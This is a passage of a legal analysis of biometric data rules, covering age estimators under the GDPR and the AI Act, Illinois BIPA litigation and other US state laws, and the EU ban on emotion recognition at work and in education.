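This result can be read as evidence against the paper's conclusion. The training didn't alter the age estimator, so its vectors must already have contained most of what was needed to match those faces. If a modest addition can turn the vectors into a working recognition system, they arguably "allow" identification under Article 4(14), whatever the company does with them.

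Marshalkin replies that the combination is a new face recognition system, so the experiment measures what the vectors contain, not what an age estimator does. On this view, the objection would also make unprocessed photographs biometric data, since they contain all the information needed to train a recognition system, but the GDPR doesn't treat them that way. The retrained estimator still missed 67% of the pairs with a large age gap, and 17% of the ordinary pairs at the stricter false match rate.

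The comparison with photographs doesn't fully answer the objection, because the vectors, unlike an untouched photograph, result from technical processing. The ImageNet classifier gives Marshalkin better support. It was built to sort pictures of everyday things, yet its miss rate fell from 76% to 9% after the same kind of training. If latent information about identity were enough to make data biometric, much ordinary image software would produce biometric data whenever a person appeared in the picture.

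The vectors are also less worrying in practice because a company that wanted to recognise its visitors would already have their photographs, and ordinary face recognition software would work better on those than a converted age estimator would. The vectors add a separate danger mainly if the company deletes the photographs and keeps the vectors.

There is less evidence for commercial products than for age estimators in general. Sumsub's was the only commercial age estimator in the test, and it was the best of the seven at telling people apart. Marshalkin accepts that an estimator built on top of a face recognition model would retain information about identity, but says nobody has deployed one. Outsiders can't easily check this when vendors keep their models secret. A developer who wanted to stay outside the definition could avoid that design and publish test results like these to help show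 that they had.

This dispute matters less under the GDPR than the paper suggests, because the purpose test already keeps an ordinary age check out of Article 9. It matters more in Illinois, where companies can owe damages for collecting face geometry without consent.

### Biometric categorisation in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no identification clause, so a developer would gain little by proving that its age estimator can't identify anyone. The original proposal included such a clause, but Access Now's *Prohibiting Biometric Categorisation* (2023) objected that it was at odds with how categorisation systems work, and legislators dropped it from the final text. If they had kept it, evidence like Marshalkin's could have taken some systems outside the rules on categorisation.

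Article 3(40) defines a biometric categorisation system as an AI system for assigning people to specific categories based on their biometric data. It excludes a feature that is "ancillary to another commercial service" and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. An example is a filter that lets online shoppers preview a product on their faces. The feature must be unusable without the main service, and a provider can't bundle it just to avoid the Act.

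The rules for a system that meets the definition depend on what it infers. The table follows the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

| Inferred from biometric data | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life, sexual orientation | Banned by Article 5(1)(g) if the system categorises people individually |
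| Ethnic origin, health, genetic data | High-risk under Annex III |
| Age, gender | Not high-risk as biometric categorisation |

Annex III covers categorisation by "sensitive or protected" characteristics. The Commission takes these to be the characteristics listed in Article 9(1) of the GDPR, which don't include age or gender. Its draft guidelines therefore exclude age checks for online betting, harmful content and tobacco vending machines, whether they use faces or typing rhythm. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) found "few surprises" in this part of the draft.

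Whether a system is high-risk under this heading depends on what it infers. A camera that estimates travellers' ages isn't high-risk, but it would be if it inferred their ethnic origin from the same images. How the output is used also matters. The border system could become high-risk under a separate heading if the authorities used age and gender to assess the risk a traveller poses.

One could read the Annex more broadly, because the word "protected" might also refer to discrimination law. Access Now's paper quotes a wider list of objectionable categories that includes gender and every ground of discrimination prohibited by Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Age is one of those grounds. The Commission's narrower reading is probably safer, because it comes from Recital 54 of the AI Act and a recital can help explain an unclear phrase.

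The distinction between race and ethnic origin looks harder to defend. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by race, but the draft's examples of high-risk systems, which are legal if they meet the requirements, include cameras that sort airport passengers by inferred ethnic origin. A vendor could try to avoid the ban by renaming its product's categories, although a regulator might well disregard the new labels.

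If an age estimator counts as a biometric categorisation system, its deployer still has one duty specific to that class, under Article 50, to tell people that the system is operating. This adds almost no burden to an online selfie check, since the user has to take part anyway.

### Child safety and later reuse

The main argument for a narrow reading is child protection. Biometric Update's *EU data protection board adopts age assurance statement with guiding principles* reports that EDPB chair Anu Talus called age assurance "essential" for keeping children away from unsuitable content, but insisted on the least intrusive method. A selfie that the operator deletes within seconds can reveal less than a passport scan, which also discloses a name and date of birth. Marshalkin argues that legal uncertainty makes companies prepare for the worst case, which slows the spread of tools that could protect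 minors.

Another problem with treating every age check as special category processing is that companies would often need the user's explicit consent. A young child may be unable to give it, and before the check the company doesn't know which users are children.

The protection children gain depends on how accurate the estimates are. Yoti reports that its software correctly places 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds under 21. A site for adults could therefore turn away nearly all minors by admitting only people who appear to be at least 21, but many users aged 18 to 20 would then need to prove their age another way.

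Pictures collected for age checks could later be reused for other purposes. Yoti has complained that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, lets pornography sites run their own age checks without requiring them to delete the data, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites*. Yoti has a commercial interest here, since a site that checks ages itself doesn't need to hire Yoti. But a pornography site that keeps its visitors' selfies could later run face recognition on them, or lose them to a thief who does. EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) warns of similar misuse, in which organisations install cameras for security and then use them for marketing or monitoring employees.

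The GDPR already forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and Article 9 would apply as soon as the site used the selfies to identify people. But a regulator may never learn that the site had started doing so. Classifying the original age check as special category processing wouldn't solve this, because a site could obtain consent and still keep the pictures. A specific duty to delete them, backed by inspections, would address the danger more directly and leave age checks available.

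Marshalkin proposes something close to this. Regulators would look at what data leaves each stage of the software and treat stored templates differently from vectors that are discarded during the calculation. An inspector can check stored files more easily than the possible uses of a vector that lasts for milliseconds. The inspection would also have to cover the rest of the website, since an age estimator can delete its copy of a selfie while another part of the site keeps the original.

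## Face and voice data under Illinois and other US state laws

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA), which took effect in October 2008, lets people sue over face scans. At the time, large companies were testing finger scans in Chicago grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. Legislators were mainly concerned that people can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint.

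### What the Illinois Act covers

BIPA protects "biometric identifiers" and gives a closed list of them: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Software that recognises people by their walk uses none of these, even if it identifies them just as well. The Act also expressly excludes photographs, signatures and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour.

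A second term, "biometric information", covers any information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, so a company can't avoid the Act by converting a fingerprint into a code. The term doesn't cover information derived from the excluded items, such as photographs.

Before collecting either kind of data, a private entity must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. Employers can make signing the release a condition of the job. Companies that hold the data can't sell it, even with consent, and must publish a retention policy. They must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first.

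Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Anyone who can prove a larger loss can claim that amount instead, and successful plaintiffs can also recover their legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held in a case against the amusement park operator Six Flags that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

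Several exclusions depend on who collects the data or why. BIPA doesn't apply to state and local government, to contractors while they work for it, or to financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. A bank can therefore scan its customers' faces without the written release that a shop would need under BIPA. Federal judges have also applied the financial exclusion to universities, because they handle student loans.

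The health-care exclusion covers information captured from patients, and information collected for treatment, payment or operations under federal health privacy law. Its limits are still in dispute. A lower court dismissed a suit over an online tool that shows shoppers how glasses would look on their faces, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, revived it on 10 July 2026, according to *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026) by DiCello Levitt, which represents the shoppers. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* explains that the court wanted more evidence on whether the exclusion applies. The railway company Union Pacific invoked the contractor exclusion, but truck drivers can continue their case over its fingerprint scans, according to Bilyk's *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield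 UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit* (2026).

### Faceprints taken from photographs

In *Sosa v. Onfido, Inc* (2022), the Northern District of Illinois rejected the argument that the photograph exclusion protects companies that scan uploaded pictures. Such companies have often relied on this argument. Fredy Sosa had verified his identity on the marketplace OfferUp by uploading photographs of his driver's licence and face. According to his complaint, Onfido's software located the face in each picture, computed a numerical "faceprint" for each and scored how similar the two were. Sosa says he never gave written consent and had almost no notice that Onfido was involved.

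Judge Marvin Aspen rejected Onfido's argument that BIPA excludes both photographs and information derived from them. He reasoned that the Act excludes photographs from its definition of "biometric identifier", but excludes information derived from them only from its separate definition of "biometric information". Data derived from a photograph can therefore still be a biometric identifier, and a faceprint is plausibly a "scan of face geometry". The judge also found no requirement that the person be physically present for the scan.

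Onfido warned that under this reading even someone who drew a portrait from a photograph would possess a scan of face geometry. Aspen declined to consider the example because Sosa had not alleged anything like it. The ruling assumed Sosa's account was true and only allowed the suit to proceed, but it followed earlier decisions against Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others.

This reading also makes practical sense, because most face recognition starts from a camera image. If everything computed from an image were excluded, the term "face geometry" would cover little.

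### Vectors that can't identify anyone

BIPA's definition of an identifier, unlike its definition of biometric information, doesn't mention identifying anyone. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, relied on this omission when he sued over photographs of him that friends had uploaded. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court for California and other western states, describes four steps in Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature:

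1. It found a face in the picture and cropped the image around it.
2. It centred and scaled the crop.
3. It converted the crop into a string of numbers, called a face signature.
4. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, then deleted the signature.

The lower court had ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, because asking every stranger in a photograph for consent would be impossible. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, including that of people who have no account. But it still ruled for Meta, holding that an "identifier" must be able to identify someone. Every item on BIPA's list is already unique to a person, so the judges thought the word "identifier" had to add a further requirement. BIPA therefore covers a company that could identify people from its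 face scans even if it never does, unlike Article 9 of the GDPR.

The judges ruled for Meta based on the evidence. A Meta product manager stated that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature and that Meta couldn't identify non-users from one. Zellmer pointed out that a signature could predict age and gender, but the judges answered that knowing someone's gender only halves the number of candidates. The prediction was also unreliable, since the software had matched Zellmer to a woman.

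One problem with the decision is that the same face signature could become a biometric identifier when the person in the picture opened an account and turned on face recognition. Face recognition normally works by comparing a signature with others, not by reverse-engineering it. Facebook could use its signatures to suggest tags for users whose templates it had stored, and Zellmer's signature couldn't identify him largely because Facebook had no template of him.

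*Zellmer* helps vendors of age estimators because the court held that an estimate of age and gender doesn't identify anyone. The ruling helps vendors less with the vectors inside the software, because an Illinois plaintiff could cite Marshalkin's experiment with extra training as evidence that those vectors can identify people.

Illinois courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on the meaning of an Illinois law. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, law professor Goldman (2024) expected BIPA litigation to slow down a lot if other courts adopted the ruling, but thought they might instead find that it didn't apply to their cases. An Illinois federal judge has since reasoned similarly about phone software that groups unnamed faces and lets the owner add the names, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants*. On appeal, the Seventh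 Circuit assumed that the data was biometric and decided the case on a different point.

### Data that stays on the phone

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies to companies that possess, collect or otherwise obtain biometric data. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, decided on 7 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that all of these words require some control over the data. The case concerned the photo gallery app on Samsung phones and tablets, which computes a template for each face it finds and groups pictures of the same person. According to the complaint, owners can't turn this feature off. They alleged that Samsung controlled the software, but the court found no plausible allegation that it could access the templates, which stayed on the plaintiffs' devices.

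The judges compared the app to a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face on paper. The prism's manufacturer doesn't possess the portraits artists make with it. An Illinois appellate court had reasoned similarly in 2022 about Apple's face and fingerprint unlocking, although Apple's customers could disable those features and delete the data.

The comparison works best for people who scan their own faces. The gallery app also makes templates of friends and passers-by who never bought a Samsung phone. If Samsung isn't collecting their data, perhaps the phone's owner is, and BIPA's definition of "private entity" includes "any individual". But legislators are unlikely to have wanted people to get a signed release before photographing their friends. Whether the ruling leaves a gap depends on which risk the Act is meant to address. A template that never leaves the phone can't be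 stolen from a company database, but someone's face has still been scanned without their consent.

Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) notes that the Seventh Circuit's decision goes against a trend of reading BIPA broadly. The decision doesn't settle how BIPA applies to biometric templates that leave the device in encrypted form. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September a federal judge in southern Illinois refused to end a class action over Apple's Photos app. Apple argued that it can't read the encrypted faceprints it syncs to its servers, but the judge held that it can still control them because it can lock, move or delete them.

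The judge ruled for Apple on cropped pictures of faces, and removed the group of users whose claims rested only on those pictures. Three questions remain for trial: whether Apple's faceprints are scans of face geometry, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the ones that stay on users' devices. Apple doesn't dispute that it had no written retention policy for the feature and didn't get written consent from Illinois users.

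### What a violation costs

Until 2023 it was unclear whether BIPA's $1,000 in damages applied once per person or once per scan. On 17 February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a new claim arises with every unlawful scan or transmission. Latrina Cothron, who brought the case, managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle, where staff scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use the computers. The court split 4–3, and the same four justices refused a rehearing that July, according to Claims Journal (2023).

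White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees, as Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reported. That total equals the damages for about 1,800 negligent violations per employee, or about 360 reckless ones.

The court answered that damages are discretionary. Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve for Defendants* (2023) cites a passage in which the court endorsed awards that compensate people and deter violations without destroying the business. In June 2023 a federal judge relied on the ruling to vacate a $228 million award in another case, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Supreme Court Declines to Reconsider Privacy Act Per Scan Damages*. But a company deciding whether to settle still couldn't know how much a judge would reduce the damages.

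The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769* changed the rule on 2 August 2024. Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits one violation, for which that person can recover at most once. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment also allows electronic signatures on the written release.

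Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers who each scan a fingerprint twice a day, 250 days a year, for three years. Each worker makes 1,500 scans, and the whole workforce makes 150,000. The table shows the most the workers could claim for unlawful collection.

| | Per scan (*Cothron*) | Per person (2024 amendment) |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, negligent violation | $1.5 million | $1,000 |
| All 100 workers, negligent | $150 million | $100,000 |
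| All 100 workers, reckless | $750 million | $500,000 |

If the warehouse also sent every scan to an outside payroll company without consent, all of these figures could double, because the amendment limits damages for collection and disclosure separately.

The amendment doesn't specify whether it applies to cases already pending. Most federal trial judges in northern Illinois who considered the question had concluded that it doesn't, as had Illinois state courts, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it does. The court treated the amendment as changing the remedy but not the standards of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Illinois courts generally apply such changes to pending cases.

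The decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois, but state courts can still rule differently, so a plaintiff with an old claim has a reason to prefer state court. Even so, Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink.

Widely used consumer products can still create large liabilities under the new limit. Techlicious put Apple's maximum exposure in the Photos case at $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of an estimated 6.5 million Illinois users. That figure predates the September ruling, which narrowed the case, and it assumes that Apple acted recklessly or intentionally.

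### Texas, Washington and Colorado

Biometric laws in other states use similar words but differ on whether the data must be used to identify someone and on who can enforce the rules.

| Law | Must the data identify someone? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Not expressly, but under *Zellmer* it must be able to | Anyone aggrieved |
| Texas, 2009 | Not expressly | Attorney general |
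| Washington, 2017 | Yes, it must be used to identify a specific individual | Attorney general |
| Washington, 2023 (consumer health data) | Yes, though images and recordings count if someone could extract a template from them | Attorney general and individuals |
| Colorado, 2024 | Some duties apply if it could identify someone, others only if it is used or intended for that | Attorney general and district attorneys |

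Texas law covers nearly the same identifiers as Illinois law, including voiceprints and records of face geometry. Companies must inform people and get their consent before capturing an identifier for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. The state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a 2025 law in force since 1 January 2026, exempts developers from the state's older biometric law when they use biometric identifiers to train or offer an AI system. The exemption does not apply if someone uses or deploys the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. For AI developers, coverage under the older law used to depend mainly on the data they used, and now also depends on what the system is used for. The exemption would probably cover a company that trained an emotion classifier on Texans' faces, but not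 one that trained a face search engine on the same pictures.

If developers later use an identifier used for training for a commercial purpose outside the exemption, the rules on possession and destruction apply again, with penalties. The 2025 law also clarifies that finding someone's picture online doesn't count as consent unless that person made it public.

Washington's 2017 biometric law excludes photographs, video and audio recordings "or data generated therefrom" from its definition of a biometric identifier. Onfido argued unsuccessfully that BIPA contains a similar exclusion. A faceprint computed from an uploaded picture therefore seems to fall outside the 2017 law, even if a company uses it to identify the person. Washington's 2023 health data law closes much of this gap for consumers by treating biometric data as health data, but it doesn't cover people acting as employees.

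Colorado's amendment, which took effect in July 2025, uses two terms. A "biometric identifier" is data that *can* be processed to identify someone uniquely, and a company must give notice before collecting it. "Biometric data" consists of identifiers that a company *uses*, or intends to use, for identification. Data generated from photographs and recordings is excluded from the second term unless it serves that purpose. (Colorado also protects neural data, under a separate definition.)

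Texas's law doesn't allow private lawsuits, but it has still led to large settlements. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years to settle claims about Facebook's face recognition. In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion, although that settlement also covered location tracking and private browsing, and the published total doesn't show how much was for the biometric claims. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. Facebook had earlier settled an Illinois class action over tagging for $650 million.

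### Products withheld or changed

Sony bars Illinois residents from buying or using its robot dog Aibo, and cites BIPA as the reason on its support page. The dog uses a camera to recognise familiar people and behave differently around them.

In May 2022, Meta turned off some augmented-reality effects on Instagram and other services in Illinois and Texas. These effects locate a user's eyes and mouth so that they can place, for example, a pair of cartoon glasses correctly. Meta said that this wasn't face recognition and that it was withdrawing the effects to avoid meritless lawsuits under the two states' laws. If Meta's description is right, this is a case of overreach, though it resulted from the threat of litigation, before any court had ruled on whether the laws covered the effects.

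For other products, the main evidence is where companies withhold features. In 2018, Google withheld a feature that matches selfies with faces in famous paintings from users in Illinois and Texas. Its Nest cameras don't recognize familiar faces in Illinois. Amazon's Ring launched a similar doorbell feature in December 2025 but left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, which restricts private use of face recognition. The companies probably skipped these places because of local laws, since it is hard to think of a commercial reason to exclude exactly those places.

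In November 2021, months after a judge approved the Illinois settlement, Facebook decided to shut down face recognition and delete more than a billion people's templates. Given the timing, BIPA probably contributed, but nothing Meta published shows how much. The change was worldwide, and Meta cited public concern and the lack of clear rules.

In 2020, while facing BIPA suits, Clearview AI told a federal court in Chicago that it was ending its contracts with private companies and with all customers in Illinois. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. The Illinois litigation therefore at least partly caused the shift towards government clients that later complicated the British case.

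Moving the processing onto the device has an obvious legal benefit after the Samsung ruling, but little evidence suggests that companies did it for that reason. Apple and Samsung both had on-device face features years before the ruling, and local processing also saves server costs and appeals to customers who care about privacy. The legal benefit is also limited, since Apple's case shows that syncing the results between a customer's phone and laptop can be enough to bring the company back within BIPA.

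### Voices in online meetings

AI meeting assistants join video calls, transcribe them and note who said what. To separate the speakers, the software typically turns short stretches of speech into vectors and groups the similar ones. This may produce only labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Some products also store a voice profile to identify the same person by name in later meetings.

In December 2025 Katelin Cruz, an Illinois resident, sued Fireflies.AI, which makes one of these assistants. Cruz says she joined a meeting in which someone else had turned the assistant on, and that it made a voiceprint of her without notice or written consent. She had no account with the company. The Ninth Circuit's view that BIPA protects non-users would help her. The court also requires that the data be able to identify someone, which could be a problem for her if the software only distinguished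 between the voices in one call.

In June 2026, a federal judge in California applied the same requirement in a different voice case against Meta. The judge refused to dismiss an Illinois woman's proposed class action because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form capable of identifying her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. Meta had won *Zellmer* because the plaintiff couldn't rebut its account of how the software worked. Another plaintiff with better technical evidence could get a different result under the same test.

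A vendor that wanted to stay outside BIPA might keep the generic labels, discard the vectors after each call and never build profiles. This might not work, because the judges in *Zellmer* left open whether a company "collects" data that it deletes almost immediately.

### The arguments over the Illinois Act

Business groups object most to the damages. White Castle called its potential liability "annihilative", and trade associations including the Restaurant Law Center asked to support it in court. After the company lost, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* urged the justices to reconsider, or at least to explain how judges should limit awards. The companies' argument is strongest for routine time clocks, where an employer could face a ruinous claim over missing paperwork even if nobody stole or misused a fingerprint.

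They also argue that the law deprives Illinois residents of harmless products. Meta's cartoon glasses are a good example. The doorbell cameras are a weaker one, because a visitor who walks up to a front door hasn't agreed to face recognition, and the Act is arguably meant to protect people in that position.

Defenders reply that compliance is cheap. A company has to write a retention policy, explain what it collects and get a signature, which since 2024 can be electronic. The Illinois Supreme Court argued similarly in the Six Flags case that the cost of complying is likely to be small compared with the irreversible harm of losing control of biometric data. This is convincing for employers and identity-checking services, which deal directly with the people they scan, but much less so for makers of photo apps and doorbells, who often have no way to contact the people in the picture.

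The other main defence is that private suits enforce the law sooner. Texas has had its law since 2009 but first sued under it in 2022, when it took Meta to court over Facebook's tagging feature. Illinois users had sued over the same feature in 2015. Private suits also gave courts repeated chances to decide what "face geometry" and "possession" mean. Companies in Texas still have to guess at such meanings from a short statute and a few settlements.

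The 2024 amendment addresses businesses' best objection and keeps private enforcement. A small employer's worst case is now closer to a heavy fine than to bankruptcy, while a company that scans millions of faces still has a strong reason to ask for consent first. But the amendment didn't change the definition of a biometric identifier, so companies that make photo apps, filters and meeting assistants still can't be sure whether their software produces one.

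## Emotion recognition under the EU ban and UK guidance

Software can judge whether a worker is angry without identifying the worker. A law that protects biometric data because the data can be used to identify people, as the Illinois Act does on the Ninth Circuit's reading, may therefore not cover such software. The EU's AI Act regulates the inference itself, but legislators described that inference in two ways. Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system", while Article 5(1)(f), which bans some of these systems, doesn't use the defined term.

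### The definition and the ban

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose and input. It covers AI systems whose purpose is to identify or infer what people feel or intend, using their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) resolve most of the differences between the two provisions by interpreting the ban in line with the definition.

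| | Definition | Ban | Commission's reading of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Identifies or infers | Infers | Identifies or infers |
| What it looks for | Emotions or intentions | Emotions | Emotions or intentions |
| What it works from | Biometric data | Not stated | Biometric data |
| Where | Anywhere | Workplaces and education | The same, including applicants |

In the Commission's terms, a system "identifies" an emotion when it matches a face or voice to an emotion already programmed into it. It "infers" one when it deduces the emotion by analysis, for example with a model that learned from data how to detect anger.

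The Commission argues mainly that, for consistency, the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. This reading extends the ban to inferring intentions but limits it to inferences from biometric data. The limit probably affects more products than the extension, because it excludes software that infers employees' moods from written messages, which the literal words of Article 5(1)(f) would cover.

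The lawyer Nora Santalu reached much the same view in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act?*, before the guidelines appeared. She thought the legislators had used their terms loosely, since Recital 44, which explains the ban, refers to biometric systems. That seems the most likely explanation, but a vendor who sells text analysis to employers is still relying on a non-binding reading that adds a condition to the article.

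### Does the ban cover intentions?

Commentators disagree about whether the Commission has answered this question. The law firm Freshfields reads paragraph 245 of the guidelines as confirming that the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks intentions seem to be left out, because the article doesn't mention them and the guidelines appear to focus on emotions.

Freshfields is right about the Commission's position. According to paragraph 245, the ban includes systems "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions", and two later paragraphs also mention both emotions and intentions. Recital 44 mentions intentions in a warning about discrimination, although the think tank also argues that it never does. The sentence that calls for the ban refers only to people's "emotional state".

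Whether the ban legally covers intentions is less settled. Paragraph 245 mostly explains why "inferring" includes "identifying", and gives consistency as the only reason for adding intentions. A court might hesitate to extend a ban when breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Dutch data protection authority also reads the ban as covering intentions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

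Santalu and the think tank both give the example of software that predicts from video calls which employees will resign. If the software first judges how happy each person looks, it infers an emotion and the ban applies on any reading. Hypothetically, a developer could instead train a model on recordings of people who later resigned or stayed, so that it produced a resignation score directly from facial movements. That version would be illegal only if the ban covers intentions. Otherwise it would be a high-risk emotion recognition system, which an employer could use if it met the requirements that start in December 2027.

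Nobody has defined "intention" either. The examples in Recital 18, such as happiness, anger and shame, are all reactions to something present. Santalu thinks an intention, such as a plan to steal or commit suicide, must involve a prediction about the future. Earlier drafts of the Act also covered "thoughts", "states of mind" and "psychological states", but legislators dropped those terms.

### Smiles, tiredness and illness

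Recital 18 excludes physical states, such as pain and fatigue, from the definition. It also excludes "readily apparent" expressions, gestures and vocal features, such as a frown or a raised voice, unless they are used to identify or infer emotions.

The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its news presenters smile at the camera. Concluding that a presenter is happy would be emotion recognition, but counting smiles isn't. Santalu suggests that this distinction reflects the science, because anyone can see a smile, but the feeling behind it is harder to establish.

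She also asks what happens if the software detects the smile and a person infers the emotion. A vendor could replace a shop assistant's "friendliness score" with a "smile rate" and leave the manager to decide what a low rate means. The broadcaster example suggests this is legal, but the test in Recital 18 is whether the expressions are used to infer emotions. It doesn't specify that the machine has to do the inferring, so a regulator could treat the manager's use as part of the system's purpose. The answer might depend on whether the vendor advertised the system as making staff happier or only as making them smile more.

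The definition excludes physical states such as fatigue, so it doesn't cover a camera that detects a lorry driver's drooping eyelids and suggests a break. An employer who used a camera to find out which office workers were bored would break the ban, although boredom and tiredness can look alike. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that anyone can reliably tell the two apart from biometric data alone. It adds that the Act doesn't distinguish moods from emotions.

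The Commission does rule out the simplest relabelling of emotions. It treats software that detects an "angry attitude" as detecting anger, and a school can't avoid the ban by measuring students' "interest and attention".

The Commission's treatment of illness is harder to follow. In one example, it says that finding out whether someone is sick isn't emotion recognition. But it also says that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work remains banned, although depression is an illness. Perhaps the Commission assumes that such a system would infer sadness or distress. That assumption might not hold for a product that inferred a diagnosis directly from someone's speech.

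### Employees, applicants and customers

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include shops, vehicles, temporary sites and virtual spaces. In its view, the ban protects trainees, volunteers and self-employed contractors as well as employees. It also applies during recruitment and probation, because applicants are in a weak position too. The Dutch regulator's interpretation also covers online learning and people who work from home.

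"Education institutions" covers public and private education at every level, including vocational schools and admission tests. The ban applies to a language-learning app that responds to its user's emotions if a school requires students to use it, but not if someone downloads it at home. The software can be identical in both cases, and its provider may not know which customers are schools.

Customers don't get the same protection. A supermarket may use cameras to judge whether a shopper is about to commit a robbery, as long as it doesn't track its staff. Such a system is high-risk but legal, like the call-centre tool that scores callers. Other prohibitions in the Act can still apply if a company uses someone's emotions to manipulate or exploit them and this causes significant harm.

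Legislators limited the ban to work and education because of the imbalance of power there. This is a good reason to protect employees first, since a worker who objects to a camera may have to look for another job, but a weaker reason for leaving out everyone else. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann, Fosch-Villaronga and two colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an airline ticket seller that detects a customer's anxiety and raises the price. Poorer customers may worry more about fares, so they could pay more.

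Access Now and other digital rights groups wanted a much wider ban, and in 2022 they called for the Act to prohibit emotion recognition in every setting. Europe's data protection authorities had taken nearly the same position, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal, the EDPB and the EDPS called inferring people's emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted exceptions only for specified uses such as health or research.

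Employees and customers often appear in the same recording. At a football stadium, cameras used to detect aggressive spectators will also film the security guards. The European Commission requires the operator to try to avoid screening staff, but accepts that this isn't always possible. As long as the results don't harm employees, it treats the system as outside the ban because assessing them isn't the system's primary objective.

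The guidelines also contain an exception that isn't in the Act. A call centre may analyse its employees' emotions for their own training if nobody in human resources sees the results and they can't affect promotion or assessment. A drama school may do the same in role-play exercises that don't count towards a student's grade. Article 5(1)(f) has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so an employer who relied on the training exception would need a court to accept the Commission's view of the ban's purpose.

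### Emotion recognition as an extra feature

Many products that detect emotions were built mainly for another purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the EU ban applies to a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions, or to exam software that monitors for cheating and also detects signs of emotion.

The guidelines seem clearer than this suggests. In one example, the ban doesn't apply to eye-tracking software that a university uses to check whether students are looking at forbidden notes, but it would if the university also used the software to detect anxiety. In another, the Commission treats tools that monitor the emotional tone of team video calls as banned, even though their usual purpose is to prevent conflicts.

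A footnote goes further and describes the banned technology as including systems *capable* of inferring emotions when a provider puts them on the market. Taken literally, this would turn a purpose test into a capability test, and a vendor could break the law by selling employers a transcription tool with an unused emotion feature. A footnote is weak support for such a broad reading, especially since the stadium example depends on the system's primary objective. Still, a cautious vendor would disable the feature for employers and schools in the EU.

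A system that reports results only for a group may still count as emotion recognition. For example, software that scores each face in a meeting and then displays an average has already inferred each person's emotions. Measuring the general noise and mood of a crowd isn't emotion recognition, because the system doesn't infer the emotions of any particular person.

### Medical and safety exceptions

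The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Employers can't use the exception for general wellbeing, job satisfaction or routine stress monitoring. They can use systems that help employees with autism or make work more accessible to people who are blind or deaf.

Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. An employer may measure stress or lack of concentration where either creates a specific danger, for example among people who operate dangerous machines or handle hazardous chemicals. Even then, the employer must check whether a less intrusive method would work, and it can't reuse the data to assess performance.

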